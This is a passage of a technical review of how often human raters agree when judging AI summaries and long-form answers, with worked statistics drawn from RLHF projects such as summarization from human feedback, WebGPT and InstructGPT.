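# Measured agreement among expert and trained raters of AI summaries and long-form answers

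## The texts, the raters and the measures of agreement

AI summaries and long-form answers have no answer key, so developers and evaluators ask people to judge how good they are. Those people often disagree. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which people reach the same verdict when they judge the same text independently. In many studies, raters choosing the better of two texts agree roughly 60 to 75 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

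Two raters can both understand a text correctly and still prefer different summaries of it. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints several summaries, each a line or two long, of a post on the discussion site Reddit. In the post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is nervous about his first ever date, which is tomorrow at the beach, despite having had a girlfriend for three years. He met the girl a few days ago at a festival, where they talked, danced a bit and held hands, and they are going to cycle to the beach. One summary mentions the girl he met a few days ago, the beach, and his questions about what to bring and what to do. Another mentions the first date, the cycling, his nerves and his request for the same tips, but leaves out the girl. A reader who thinks he posted only because he is inexperienced will prefer the summary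 that mentions the first date. But he also writes that the two have already spent time together, so this isn't a standard first date, and a reader who noticed that line could reasonably prefer the summary that mentions the girl.

Stiennon and colleagues don't report ratings of those two summaries, but they do for a harder pair. The source text is by a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14. She dreads shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is also having trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covers both worries but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, so it isn't typical of their data.

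### Texts and rating formats

The Reddit summaries had to stay under 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and a rater can check each against the post. A long-form answer explains something in a paragraph or more and has no single correct wording. It often comes without a source text, so the rater has to know the subject or look it up. The most demanding texts to rate are reports from "deep-research" systems, which search the literature and write up what they find with citations. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had experts read and rank three such reports at a time, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes.

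The usual format, both for training models and for checking benchmarks, is the pairwise comparison, in which the rater says which of two texts is better. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) brings together 3,478 comparisons of overall quality, each consisting of a question, two answers and a human choice. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing is generally easier than scoring, and that raters can judge each text against the other instead of holding a private standard steady from one item to the next. However, a single choice carries little information, because it doesn't record the reason for the preference or the size of the difference.

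Raters sometimes judge two texts equally good, so every study needs a rule for counting ties. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, many projects treat "equal" as an even chance for either text, many also offer an "incomparable" option and discard those pairs, and at least one forbids ties. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a 9-point scale from one summary to the other. When they computed agreement, they ignored the confidence and dropped every comparison in which either rater was indifferent. That probably removes many of the closest comparisons, so two studies with different tie rules could report different agreement rates for the same raters.

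Raters using a numeric scale score one text at a time. Stiennon and colleagues used a seven-point scale for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and defined some of the points in words. For example, a summary that contained anything absent from the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Without such definitions, two raters can rank the texts in the same order but never give any of them the same score.

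The remaining format splits quality into a set of written requirements, called criteria, and the rater marks each one as met or not met. For instance, a criterion might require that an answer about chest pain tell the user to seek emergency care. A set of criteria is called a rubric. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes a large example, HealthBench, which pairs 5,000 health conversations with rubrics that physicians wrote.

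### Raters

Here, "researchers" means the people who design the rating task and write its instructions. Their own judgment can be the standard for a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues aimed for summaries that were as good as possible in their own judgment, and hired other people because they could not make enough comparisons themselves.

The researchers hired trained labelers, meaning paid raters whom researchers instruct and usually screen or correct. During paid training, the labelers saw which summary the researchers had chosen in some comparisons, and why. The team kept those who passed a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers, held office hours for them, and fired the lowest performers. The remaining labelers therefore agree with the researchers partly because those who agreed less were removed. Even so, the instructions listed six qualities only in rough order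 of weight, with the caveat that "there aren't hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions."

A crowd worker comes through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and gets little or no training for the task. A domain expert has a qualification or work experience in the subject of the text. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a whitepaper from the evaluation company Forum AI, describes expert raters such as tenured scholars and journalists with decades on one beat. The five raters in the study by Hwang and colleagues had four doctorates and a master's degree between them. The recruitment site doesn't show whether a rater is an expert, since those five came from Upwork, the freelancing site where Stiennon and colleagues found some of their labelers.

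### What the verdicts are for

One use is training. A reward model is a model that developers train on human comparisons to predict which text people will prefer. It takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, the score *r*. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If the two texts have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if A's score is 1 higher and 88 percent if it is 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices people made, and the loss on each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the writing model to produce texts with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

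If all seven verdicts on the wedding post went into training, the best-fitting lead for summary A would be log(4/3), or about 0.29, which reflects the near-even split. But Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one verdict per comparison, so for most pairs the data show only one person's choice, not how others would have chosen.

Expert verdicts also serve as a reference where no answer key exists, both for testing models and for testing whether non-experts with AI assistance judge well. Hwang and colleagues list a dozen benchmarks for research reports whose makers checked the automated scores against human ones. The standard design for testing assisted non-experts is "sandwiching", which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. Non-experts try to get reliable work from a model that knows more than they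 do, and experts judge only at the end whether they succeeded. The design treats the experts' evaluation as the upper bound on the quality of supervision. The paper's own first experiment used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so expert disagreement never came up. Open-ended work, such as the software requirement documents in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), can't avoid the problem that way. If two experts would give different verdicts on the same document, the gap between the non-experts and one expert may be no larger than the gap between the two experts.

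### Agreement rate and chance

The agreement rate is the share of jointly rated items on which two raters give the same verdict. With more than two raters, the rate is commonly averaged over all pairs, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) gives the formula. The seven labelers on the wedding post form 21 pairs. Four labelers chose A and three chose B, which makes six agreeing pairs for A and three for B, so the agreement rate is 9 of 21, or 43 percent.

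An average over pairs of raters can hide one rater who differs from the rest. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. On average, two obstetricians agree on 73 percent of the recordings. One obstetrician calls 60 percent of the recordings abnormal, while the others call 30 to 45 percent abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement rises to 88 percent.

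People who guess will also agree some of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is agreement above what guessing would give, as a share of the most that anyone could gain:

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than guessing, and a negative value means worse. Here are the verdicts of two of the obstetricians:

| | Second: abnormal | Second: normal | Total |
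|---|---|---|---|
| First: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two raters agree on 17 of 20 recordings (0.85). The first labels 30 percent of the recordings abnormal and the second 45 percent. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, both would say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 and both would say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52, and agreement corrected for chance is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

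Now suppose that two raters mark 20 answers against a single criterion that nearly every answer meets. Both mark 17 answers as met, the first rater alone marks one more as met, and the second alone marks two more. The agreement rate is 0.85 again. But the first rater has marked 90 percent as met and the second 95 percent, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86, and the corrected figure is about −0.07. That seems too harsh for 17 matches out of 20, though it is partly justified, because the raters never agreed that an answer had failed. The corrected figure is also very sensitive to single answers. If both raters had failed one of the answers they both passed, it would rise to 0.32, while the agreement rate would stay at 0.85.

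Criterion grading has this problem whenever most answers meet most criteria. Pairwise comparisons largely avoid it if the order of the two texts is random, because chance agreement then stays near one half and the formula reduces to twice the agreement rate minus 1. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language research, James (2026) discusses the effect of such label imbalance and recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining the pattern of disagreements. The intervals can be wide. For the five obstetricians, Vanbelle and colleagues get a corrected figure of 0.45 with a 95 percent interval from 0.22 to 0.67.

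The named coefficients differ mostly in how they define chance and what data they accept:

- Cohen's kappa is the calculation above. It takes two raters and computes chance from each one's own label frequencies.
- Fleiss' kappa takes any fixed number of raters and pools their label frequencies, as if the raters were interchangeable.
- Krippendorff's alpha also pools, with a correction for small samples. It tolerates missing ratings and works for ordered and numeric scales as well as categories.
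- The intraclass correlation is for numeric scores. In the version that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* uses, it splits the variance of the scores into differences between items, differences between raters, and a remainder, and reports the items' share.

The definition of chance hardly matters for the obstetricians' table, since pooling the frequencies only changes the coefficient from 0.69 to 0.68. The range of texts can matter far more. If the items contribute a variance of 1 and everything else together contributes 1, the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If the same raters score more similar texts just as carefully, and the item variance is 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.2. A low coefficient can therefore result from careless raters or from tested systems that write equally well.

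### Reliability and validity

None of these measures can show that the raters are right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, whether the result is correct. Agreement is evidence of reliability, but raters can agree because they misread the instructions in the same way or share a false assumption. This is also true of experts, whose labels are often treated as correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, a medium that most 19th-century physicists accepted as the carrier of light. A survey of them would have found high agreement that the aether existed, although it does not.

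Goldfarb and colleagues report an alpha of 0.72 between experts who judged the neutrality of AI answers about the news. The experts applied editorial standards that the company had written and had revised wherever disagreement persisted. The figure is good evidence that trained people can apply the standards consistently, but neither it nor more rating under the same standards can show whether the standards capture neutrality. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on AI in education, recommends checks from outside the rating task, such as whether labels predict the outcome they are meant to represent. For summaries, one could quiz people who have read only the summary on what the post was about.

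Disagreement between raters bears on validity when there is a right answer. Two raters who choose different summaries can't both be right, so frequent disagreement limits how often a single rater can be right on average. Some pairs of summaries may have no right answer. Goldfarb and colleagues call disagreements over such pairs "reasonable pluralism" and pass them to a larger group of experts, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree either.

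## What an agreement rate between 60 and 75 percent implies

Suppose two raters agree on the better of two summaries 73 percent of the time. Perhaps every pair contains a better summary and each rater identifies it 84 percent of the time. Or perhaps the raters agree completely on just under half of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. These two explanations have very different consequences for training or testing a model on the labels. We can quantify each possibility with simple models of how people choose, and roughly check them against a few datasets that have several judgments per pair.

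### Two options and four

Agreement rates from tasks with different numbers of options should be corrected for chance before they are compared. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), two researchers on the project picked the same summary out of four 61 percent of the time. In the later project by Stiennon and colleagues, researchers choosing between two summaries agreed 73 percent of the time. Guessing would give 25 percent agreement with four options and 50 percent with two. The corrected figures are (0.61 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.48 and (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.46, a difference well within their margins of about 0.07 and 0.08. By the same arithmetic, 61 percent agreement on four options is equivalent to about 74 percent on two.

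This conversion assumes that guesses spread evenly over the four summaries. If two of the four are obviously bad, raters who rule those out and then guess will agree half the time, so 61 percent agreement becomes only 0.22 on the corrected scale. Obviously bad summaries are less likely here because all four came from a single model, but random sampling does sometimes produce one.

### Independent errors

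*Structured Credal Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of the simplest model. Each item has a correct answer, each rater gets it wrong at some fixed rate, and one rater's mistakes carry no information about another's. Two raters then disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. If each is right with probability p, then

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

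At 73 percent agreement, the probability p that each rater is right is 0.84. Both raters are right on 70 percent of the pairs and both are wrong on about 3 percent. Agreement of 60 percent gives a p of 0.72, and 75 percent gives 0.85. Even 55 percent agreement, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, would mean that each rater is right about two-thirds of the time.

The raters needn't be equally accurate. If one rater were always right and the other were right 73 percent of the time, they would also agree 73 percent of the time, and you couldn't tell from the rate alone which rater was more accurate. With many labels per item, you can estimate each rater's accuracy separately. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) does this for people who labeled the meanings of words.

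*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) gives an upper limit on accuracy that doesn't require raters' errors to be independent. It assumes only that when one rater is right, the others are at least as likely as usual to be right. For a large group of raters, average accuracy then can't exceed the square root of the agreement rate. At 73 percent agreement the limit is 85 percent, so the 84 percent estimate that assumes independent errors is close to the maximum.

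### Clear pairs and coin flips

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, start from a different assumption. Some items are easy and everyone gives the same verdict. The others are hard, and each rater independently tosses a coin. If a share e of the pairs is easy,

agreement = e + (1 − e) / 2

If raters always agree on easy pairs and flip a coin on the rest, 73 percent agreement means that 46 percent of the pairs are easy. This share equals the chance-corrected agreement. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman show that kappa estimates the easy share in their model when labels are equally frequent in easy and hard items.

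On this model, 540 of every 1,000 pairs would be coin flips, and two raters would match on 270 of those by chance. Those matches would make up 37 percent of their 730 agreements. Keeping only the pairs on which five raters are unanimous would cut the share of chance agreements to about 7 percent, but it would also discard half the data.

The coin flips have some empirical support. In earlier work on metaphor, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman found that some people withdrew their own markings when they looked at them again four to eight weeks later. They still call the model a simplification, since items vary in difficulty and people also make mistakes on easy ones. The model is surely too stark for summaries, because a rater who mildly prefers one summary isn't choosing at random.

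### The label ceiling

The two models imply different limits on how well anyone could predict the labels. The label ceiling is the highest agreement with single human labels that any judge, human or machine, could reach. For a given pair of texts, let m be the share of raters who choose the more popular one, so m is between 0.5 and 1. A judge who doesn't know which rater's label will be used can do no better than pick the more popular text, which matches a random rater's choice with probability m. Two random raters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)².

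That second quantity is never larger than m, so the ceiling can't be lower than the agreement rate. It equals the agreement rate when every pair is either unanimous or an even split. At the other extreme, every pair has the same m, and the ceiling is the accuracy p from the independent-error model. Any mixture of pairs falls between the two, because m² + (1 − m)² is a convex function of m. The calculated values are:

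| Agreement rate | Coin-flip pairs, if the rest are unanimous | Accuracy of each rater, if errors are independent | Label ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 72% | 60–72% |
| 65% | 70% | 77% | 65–77% |
| 70% | 60% | 82% | 70–82% |
| 73% | 54% | 84% | 73–84% |
| 75% | 50% | 85% | 75–85% |

If people agree with each other 73 percent of the time, an automated judge that matches 73 percent of single labels could already be doing as well as possible, or it could still improve by 11 percentage points.

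The ceiling applies only to matching single labels. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56.0 percent of the time, and an AI judge matched the human majority 72.0 percent of the time. At 56 percent agreement, a judge can match single labels at most 67 percent of the time, but a majority is easier to predict. If the raters' errors are independent, a perfect judge would match a majority of three about 75 percent of the time. The gap between 56 and 72 percent therefore doesn't show that the AI judge was better than a person, because the first figure is for matching a single vote and the second is for matching a majority.

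Estimating the ceiling directly takes many labels per pair. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, uses panels of five. Its first estimate is the average share of votes that went to the winning design, 0.741. Its second, 0.767, gives a perfect judge full credit on pairs the panel decided and half credit on pairs that split the panel. The paper treats a model accuracy above 0.78 as a warning sign of leaked data or a faulty reference.

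Using the winner's share overestimates the ceiling, because a design can win a vote of five by luck. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by the first formula, when the true ceiling is 0.50. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) addresses the same problem in estimating the lowest error any classifier could reach. It proves a bound on the bias that shrinks as the number of labels per item grows, though the bias is evidently still large with five.

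### What a majority of three can predict

The two models predict different results when the majority vote of three labelers is compared with a fourth person's separate rating of the same pair. If errors are independent, voting cancels some of them. At 72 percent agreement, each labeler is right 83 percent of the time and the majority of three is right 92 percent of the time, so the majority should match the fourth rater about 78 percent of the time. If the pairs are a mix of clear cases and coin flips, the match should stay at 72 percent, because the labelers already agree on the clear cases and a majority vote on a coin flip predicts the fourth rating no better than a single vote does.

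Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. That is most of the increase predicted if raters' errors were independent, but the result covers only the part of the training data with enough shared ratings. The majority was also compared with a researcher rather than a fourth labeler, and labelers and researchers aren't interchangeable. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77.7 percent of the time, but with each other only 68.6 percent, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent. If all three rates covered the same pairs and people, the labeler-researcher rate could not be above about 71 percent, so the averages probably cover different pairs or different labelers.

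The paper's appendix has a cleaner test, in which the researchers compared each labeler with an ensemble of at least three other labelers. "Supervised" models were trained on example summaries, and model sizes are in billions of parameters. The third column is calculated, and it would match the second if the coin-flip model were correct.

| Source of both summaries | Labeler and another labeler | Labeler and majority of three, if errors are independent | Labeler and ensemble, observed |
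|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised, Reddit | 68.6 ± 1.7% | 74.4% | 74.4 ± 2.0% |
| 6.7B supervised, Reddit | 70.8 ± 2.6% | 76.9% | 73.1 ± 2.9% |
| 6.7B human feedback, Reddit | 60.4 ± 5.9% | 64.5% | 66.0 ± 7.6% |
| 6.7B supervised, news | 66.9 ± 4.3% | 72.5% | 74.5 ± 6.8% |

The ensemble does better in every row, but only the first row is precise enough to provide much evidence. The prediction matches that row exactly, though this is partly luck, since some ensembles may have had more than three members, which would make the prediction slightly higher. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gain on a different task, in which people and AI models classified texts with a codebook. Using the majority label of three human coders instead of individual coders' labels raised alpha with the AI models by 0.08 on average.

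Disagreement over summaries probably doesn't come entirely from raters guessing on hard pairs, but that doesn't mean every pair is equally hard. If four-fifths of the pairs followed the independent-error model and the rest were a mix of clear cases and pairs on which raters guess, a majority of three would gain about 5 points, as Stiennon and colleagues observed. The label ceiling would then be about 81 percent, close to the top of its range.

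The gain also does not show that the outvoted labelers were mistaken. If 83 percent of people preferred one summary in every pair, 17 percent sincerely preferred the other, and nobody misread anything, the predictions would be the same, because they depend only on the vote shares.

### The gap in quality

The Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that a rater chooses one over the other. Under this model, some pairs may be harder to judge because their scores are closer. The expected agreement between two raters is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 61 percent when they differ by 1, 79 percent when they differ by 2, and 91 percent when they differ by 3. Agreement of 60 to 75 percent corresponds to differences of about 1.0 to 1.8.

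Hwang and colleagues found that their expert raters agreed less on close pairs. The experts agreed on 55.3 percent of pairs comparing the two best research systems, which were close in quality, and on 73.1 percent of pairs comparing the best and worst systems. Among the researchers in the project by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement ranged from about 65 percent on the hardest type of comparison to about 80 percent on the easiest. The hardest type was between two summaries from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. Developers often need labels for such pairs, so their agreement rates could fall as training goes on even if the labelers don't change.

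Raters with the same taste can still disagree often when the two responses are close in quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 percent went against the order of the underlying scores. Two raters simulated this way would agree between 55 and 66 percent of the time. Training on the noisy labels still produced the same scaling trend as training on clean ones, with a slightly looser fit.

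However, a score difference in this model reflects both quality and how careful the raters were. Careless raters shrink every difference because their choices are closer to an even split. The only way to tell careless raters from pairs that are close in quality is to have other people rate the same pairs.

### Ties

The treatment of ties can move a rate by more than any plausible difference between raters. Take 100 pairs and two raters who each call a fifth of them ties, independently of each other. Both make a choice on 64 pairs, and suppose they choose the same text on 48 of those. On 32 pairs one rater calls a tie and the other doesn't, and on the remaining 4 both call a tie. The calculated agreement rates are:

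| Rule | Agreement | Expected from guessing | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a tie | 75% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Tie against a choice counts as disagreement | 52% | 36% | 0.25 |
| Tie against a choice earns half credit | 68% | 52% | 0.33 |
| Tie against a choice earns full credit | 84% | 68% | 0.50 |

Correcting for chance narrows the spread but doesn't remove it. The 52 percent is better than it looks, because raters who guessed would agree only 36 percent of the time under that rule.

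Hwang and colleagues counted a tie against a choice as disagreement and got 55.0 percent agreement. They say half credit for those cases would raise the figure to 82.9 percent, but half credit can't add that much. Even if all of the 45 percent counted as disagreements were ties against choices, half credit would raise the rate by only 22.5 points, to 77.5 percent. The reported figure would fit full credit, in which case about 28 percent of the comparisons were ties against choices and about 17 percent were opposite choices. Half credit would then give 69 percent, and dropping ties would give at most 76 percent.

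The experts may have picked opposite winners in only about one comparison in six, a much milder disagreement than their 55 percent agreement rate suggests. Their rate also isn't comparable with the 73 percent from Stiennon and colleagues, because that figure leaves out ties.

### Bias that raters share

All the accuracy estimates above fail if raters tend to make the same mistakes. Passonneau and Carpenter give the extreme case of two raters who are always wrong on a two-way choice and therefore always agree.

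This could easily go unnoticed in a milder case. Suppose that on 80 percent of pairs, raters choose the better summary 84 percent of the time. On the other 20 percent, the worse summary contains a fluent, plausible false claim, and 84 percent of raters choose it. Raters agree 73 percent of the time on both kinds of pair, so the independent-error formula gives an accuracy of 84 percent, but the true accuracy is 70 percent. A majority of three would still match a fourth rater more often than a single rater does, so the voting test would not reveal the problem, even though the majority would be wrong on 93 percent of the misleading pairs.

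Comparing two groups of raters can expose a bias that only one group has. Ziegler and colleagues give three agreement rates for choosing the best of four summaries: 61 percent between two researchers, 46 percent between two labelers, and 38 percent between a researcher and a labeler. If both groups were aiming at the same answers and making independent errors, with wrong choices spread evenly, the researcher-labeler rate should be about 53 percent, between the other two. The observed rate is 15 points lower, about three times its reported margin of 5 points. For the project's other task with published rates, choosing the most positive continuation of a story, the same calculation gives 47 percent and the observed rate was 44 percent, so there is no sign that the two groups used different standards on that task.

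The gap probably exists because the labelers shared a way of judging summaries that the researchers did not. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked whether a summary copied sentences from the source, as a quick test of accuracy. However, the three rates come from a table in the appendix, while the main text gives 46 percent as the rate between researchers and labelers. If the main text is correct, most of the gap disappears.

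## Agreement recorded in projects that trained models on human feedback

Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 labeler choices, and it summarized Reddit posts mostly by copying sentences from them. The labelers liked these summaries, but the researchers didn't. OpenAI's next summarization project changed how it hired and trained labelers to avoid the same disagreement. Later teams at OpenAI adopted much of that approach, while a team at Anthropic deliberately did not select labelers for agreement. Most of the agreement rates these projects published fall between 72 and 77 percent, but the projects differ in how they handled ties, which texts they used and especially how they chose raters.

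### Labelers with a standard of their own

In the 2019 project, each labeler saw a Reddit post and four summaries and had to pick the best one; ties weren't allowed. Under the brief instructions, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The data company Scale AI supplied the labelers. To measure agreement, the researchers sampled 100 queries that five labelers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered them too. All the summaries came from the model before it was trained on feedback.

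On these queries, as reported earlier, the two researchers agreed with each other 61 ± 5 percent of the time, two labelers agreed 46 ± 2 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed 38 ± 5 percent of the time. On the story task, labelers agreed with researchers more often than with each other (44 against 38 percent), as would be expected if the labelers were merely careless. On summaries, labelers agreed with each other more often than with researchers, which again suggests that they shared a habit the researchers didn't have.

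Scale's quality control may have encouraged that habit. Scale taught the task to a few labelers it trusted and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items with the real queries and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. Freelancers therefore kept the job by agreeing with the trusted labelers, and Scale only sometimes checked the work against the researchers' own choices. Any shortcut the trusted labelers used could have spread to everyone else.

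The most likely shortcut for labelers is checking whether a summary copied the post. After training, the model copied whole sentences 71 percent of the time. Labelers, voting in groups of three, preferred its summaries to the posters' own on 96 percent of posts. They preferred the first three sentences of the post to the poster's summary on 97 percent. These preferences were partly reasonable, because some of the posters' summaries were very poor. The full summary of a musician's long post about a singer was "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The copying model was also more accurate. The researchers found 26 of its 30 summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. Labelers were told to penalize inaccuracy but had no instruction to penalize copying.

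The labelers must have agreed with each other very often on these comparisons. The model's summary won 96 percent of them by majority vote of three labelers. If the same share of labelers preferred the model's summary on every post, that share was about 88 percent, and two labelers would have agreed about 79 percent of the time. Judged by agreement alone, these labels would have seemed excellent.

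The 2019 labelers' preference for copied text was probably reasonable for news articles. Stiennon and colleagues found that more carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary from the news site. Of 143 cases, the researchers reread the 20 in which the copied sentences scored at least three points higher on the seven-point scale. Thirteen of the 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained something that wasn't in the article. On Reddit posts, though, the trained labelers gave simple copying low scores. This suggests that the 2019 labelers judged Reddit summaries by a different standard. Part of the difference may also be due to the later project keeping only posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, which removed many of the worst references.

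The main text of the 2019 paper and its appendix differ on what the 46 percent measures. The same mismatch occurs for the story task, so someone probably mixed up two rows. The labelers' preference for copied text fits the appendix better.

### Training labelers to match the researchers

Ziegler's team fed labels into training as they arrived, so the model might already have learned from a bad worker's labels by the time Scale identified that person. Stiennon and colleagues instead sent out comparisons in large batches and spent far more time with the labelers. Before hiring most of the labelers, they did many comparisons themselves, hired a few people to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted the instructions.

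After the paid training, labelers began the main work. For each comparison, they first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss. They then compared the summaries. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could calculate agreement and show labelers where they had differed from others. Most batches also included one standard comparison, between the supervised model's summaries and the posters' own, to check whether the labelers' preferences were drifting, and these preferences stayed roughly constant.

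The researchers occasionally did the labelers' task themselves. For each labeler, they found the confidence level at which they could expect a rating to match a researcher's choice 80 percent of the time. They used only ratings above that level to choose between reward models. A reward model's accuracy should therefore be higher on those ratings than on ordinary ones.

The main agreement rates cover pairs in which both summaries came from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, because the researchers had labeled more of these pairs than any other type. Labelers matched researchers 77 ± 2 percent of the time, and researchers matched each other 73 ± 4 percent. Across the whole training set, labelers matched researchers about 73 percent of the time and each other 72 percent. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent for the least proficient labelers on the hardest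 pairs to about 85 percent for the most proficient on the easiest.

The 4-point difference is too uncertain to conclude from the 77 percent that labelers outdid the researchers. The margins are standard errors, so the difference has a standard error of about √(2² + 4²) = 4.5 points and a 95 percent interval from −5 to +13 points. This calculation treats the two rates as independent, which is only roughly true because the researchers' choices enter both. The 77 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 69 percent agreement between two labelers on this type of pair, which suggests that the averages cover different pairs or different labelers.

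Corrected for chance, agreement between a researcher and a labeler rose from 0.17 in the 2019 project to 0.46 in the 2020 training set, while agreement between two researchers barely changed. This is what you would expect if the labeler training worked, but the projects also used different models and different numbers of options, which may explain part of the rise. By the end, a labeler agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher did. More training probably could not have raised agreement much further, since the researchers had no single standard to teach.

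Labelers agreed more often when one summary was a deliberate improvement on the other. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits to improve existing summaries. Other people then compared the two versions without knowing which was edited, and chose the edited one about 85 percent of the time. They chose it 89 percent of the time when the edit lengthened the summary, but only 76 percent when the edit shortened it. Shorter summaries often leave out some detail, and the second rater may not have thought the brevity was worth the loss.

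### Long answers with references

Comparing two answers took labelers about 10 minutes in *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), whereas a labeler can check a 48-token summary against a post in a few minutes. WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model that searched the web and quoted passages to support its answers. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In the full version of the task, a labeler rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well they supported each claim, compared the two answers on several qualities and then gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale with "equally good" in the middle. For most of the project, everything except the overall verdict was optional in nine out of ten comparisons.

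The researchers recruited 56 contractors as labelers. Most had at least an undergraduate degree, and five of them did about half the work. Each labeler started with a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked the results by hand. For the comparison task, the researchers and every labeler completed the same set of about 100 items. Researchers and labelers agreed 74 percent of the time, and labelers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

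These rates look the same as those for short summaries, but the tie rule was different. When one person called the answers equal and the other chose one, Nakano and colleagues counted half an agreement, whereas the summarization team dropped such pairs. If each labeler independently called one pair in ten equal, and two neutral verdicts counted as full agreement, dropping ties would raise the 73 percent to 78 percent. If each labeler called one pair in five equal, it would rise to 83 percent. So the labelers may have agreed more often about long answers than the earlier labelers did about short summaries, which is surprising because a long answer contains more to disagree about.

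The instructions are a plausible reason for the 73 percent agreement. They gave labelers a rough order of priority for the final verdict, starting with whether an answer contained unsupported information and then whether it answered the core question. Labelers didn't have to find out whether a claim was true, only whether a reliable reference supported it or it was common knowledge, because the researchers thought independent fact-checking would be too difficult and subjective. This probably removed a lot of disagreement, but two careful labelers following these instructions would both accept a false claim if a normally reliable source had made the mistake. The 73 percent therefore measures agreement about how useful and well supported the answers were, and is little evidence of whether raters can recognize a true answer.

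The team doubted whether such detailed criteria matched what ordinary readers want. To compare WebGPT with the most popular answers on Reddit, the team removed the references and hired new contractors who had never seen the long instructions. These contractors got a page of simple instructions, which included checking facts with a search engine.

### Screened and unscreened labelers

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT by having labelers judge answers to almost any kind of prompt that OpenAI's customers submitted. Only 4 percent of the prompts asked for summaries, while nearly half asked for new text such as a story or an advertisement. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per ranking.

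The team put candidates through a screening test and hired about 40. Candidates had to rank answers much as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement. They also had to recognize sensitive content, write good replies to sensitive prompts and list the cultural groups and topics for which they felt able to spot offensive speech. The team then hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the test, to find out whether the model would please people who hadn't trained it. The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5 percent of the time, compared with 77.3 ± 1.3 percent for the unscreened group.

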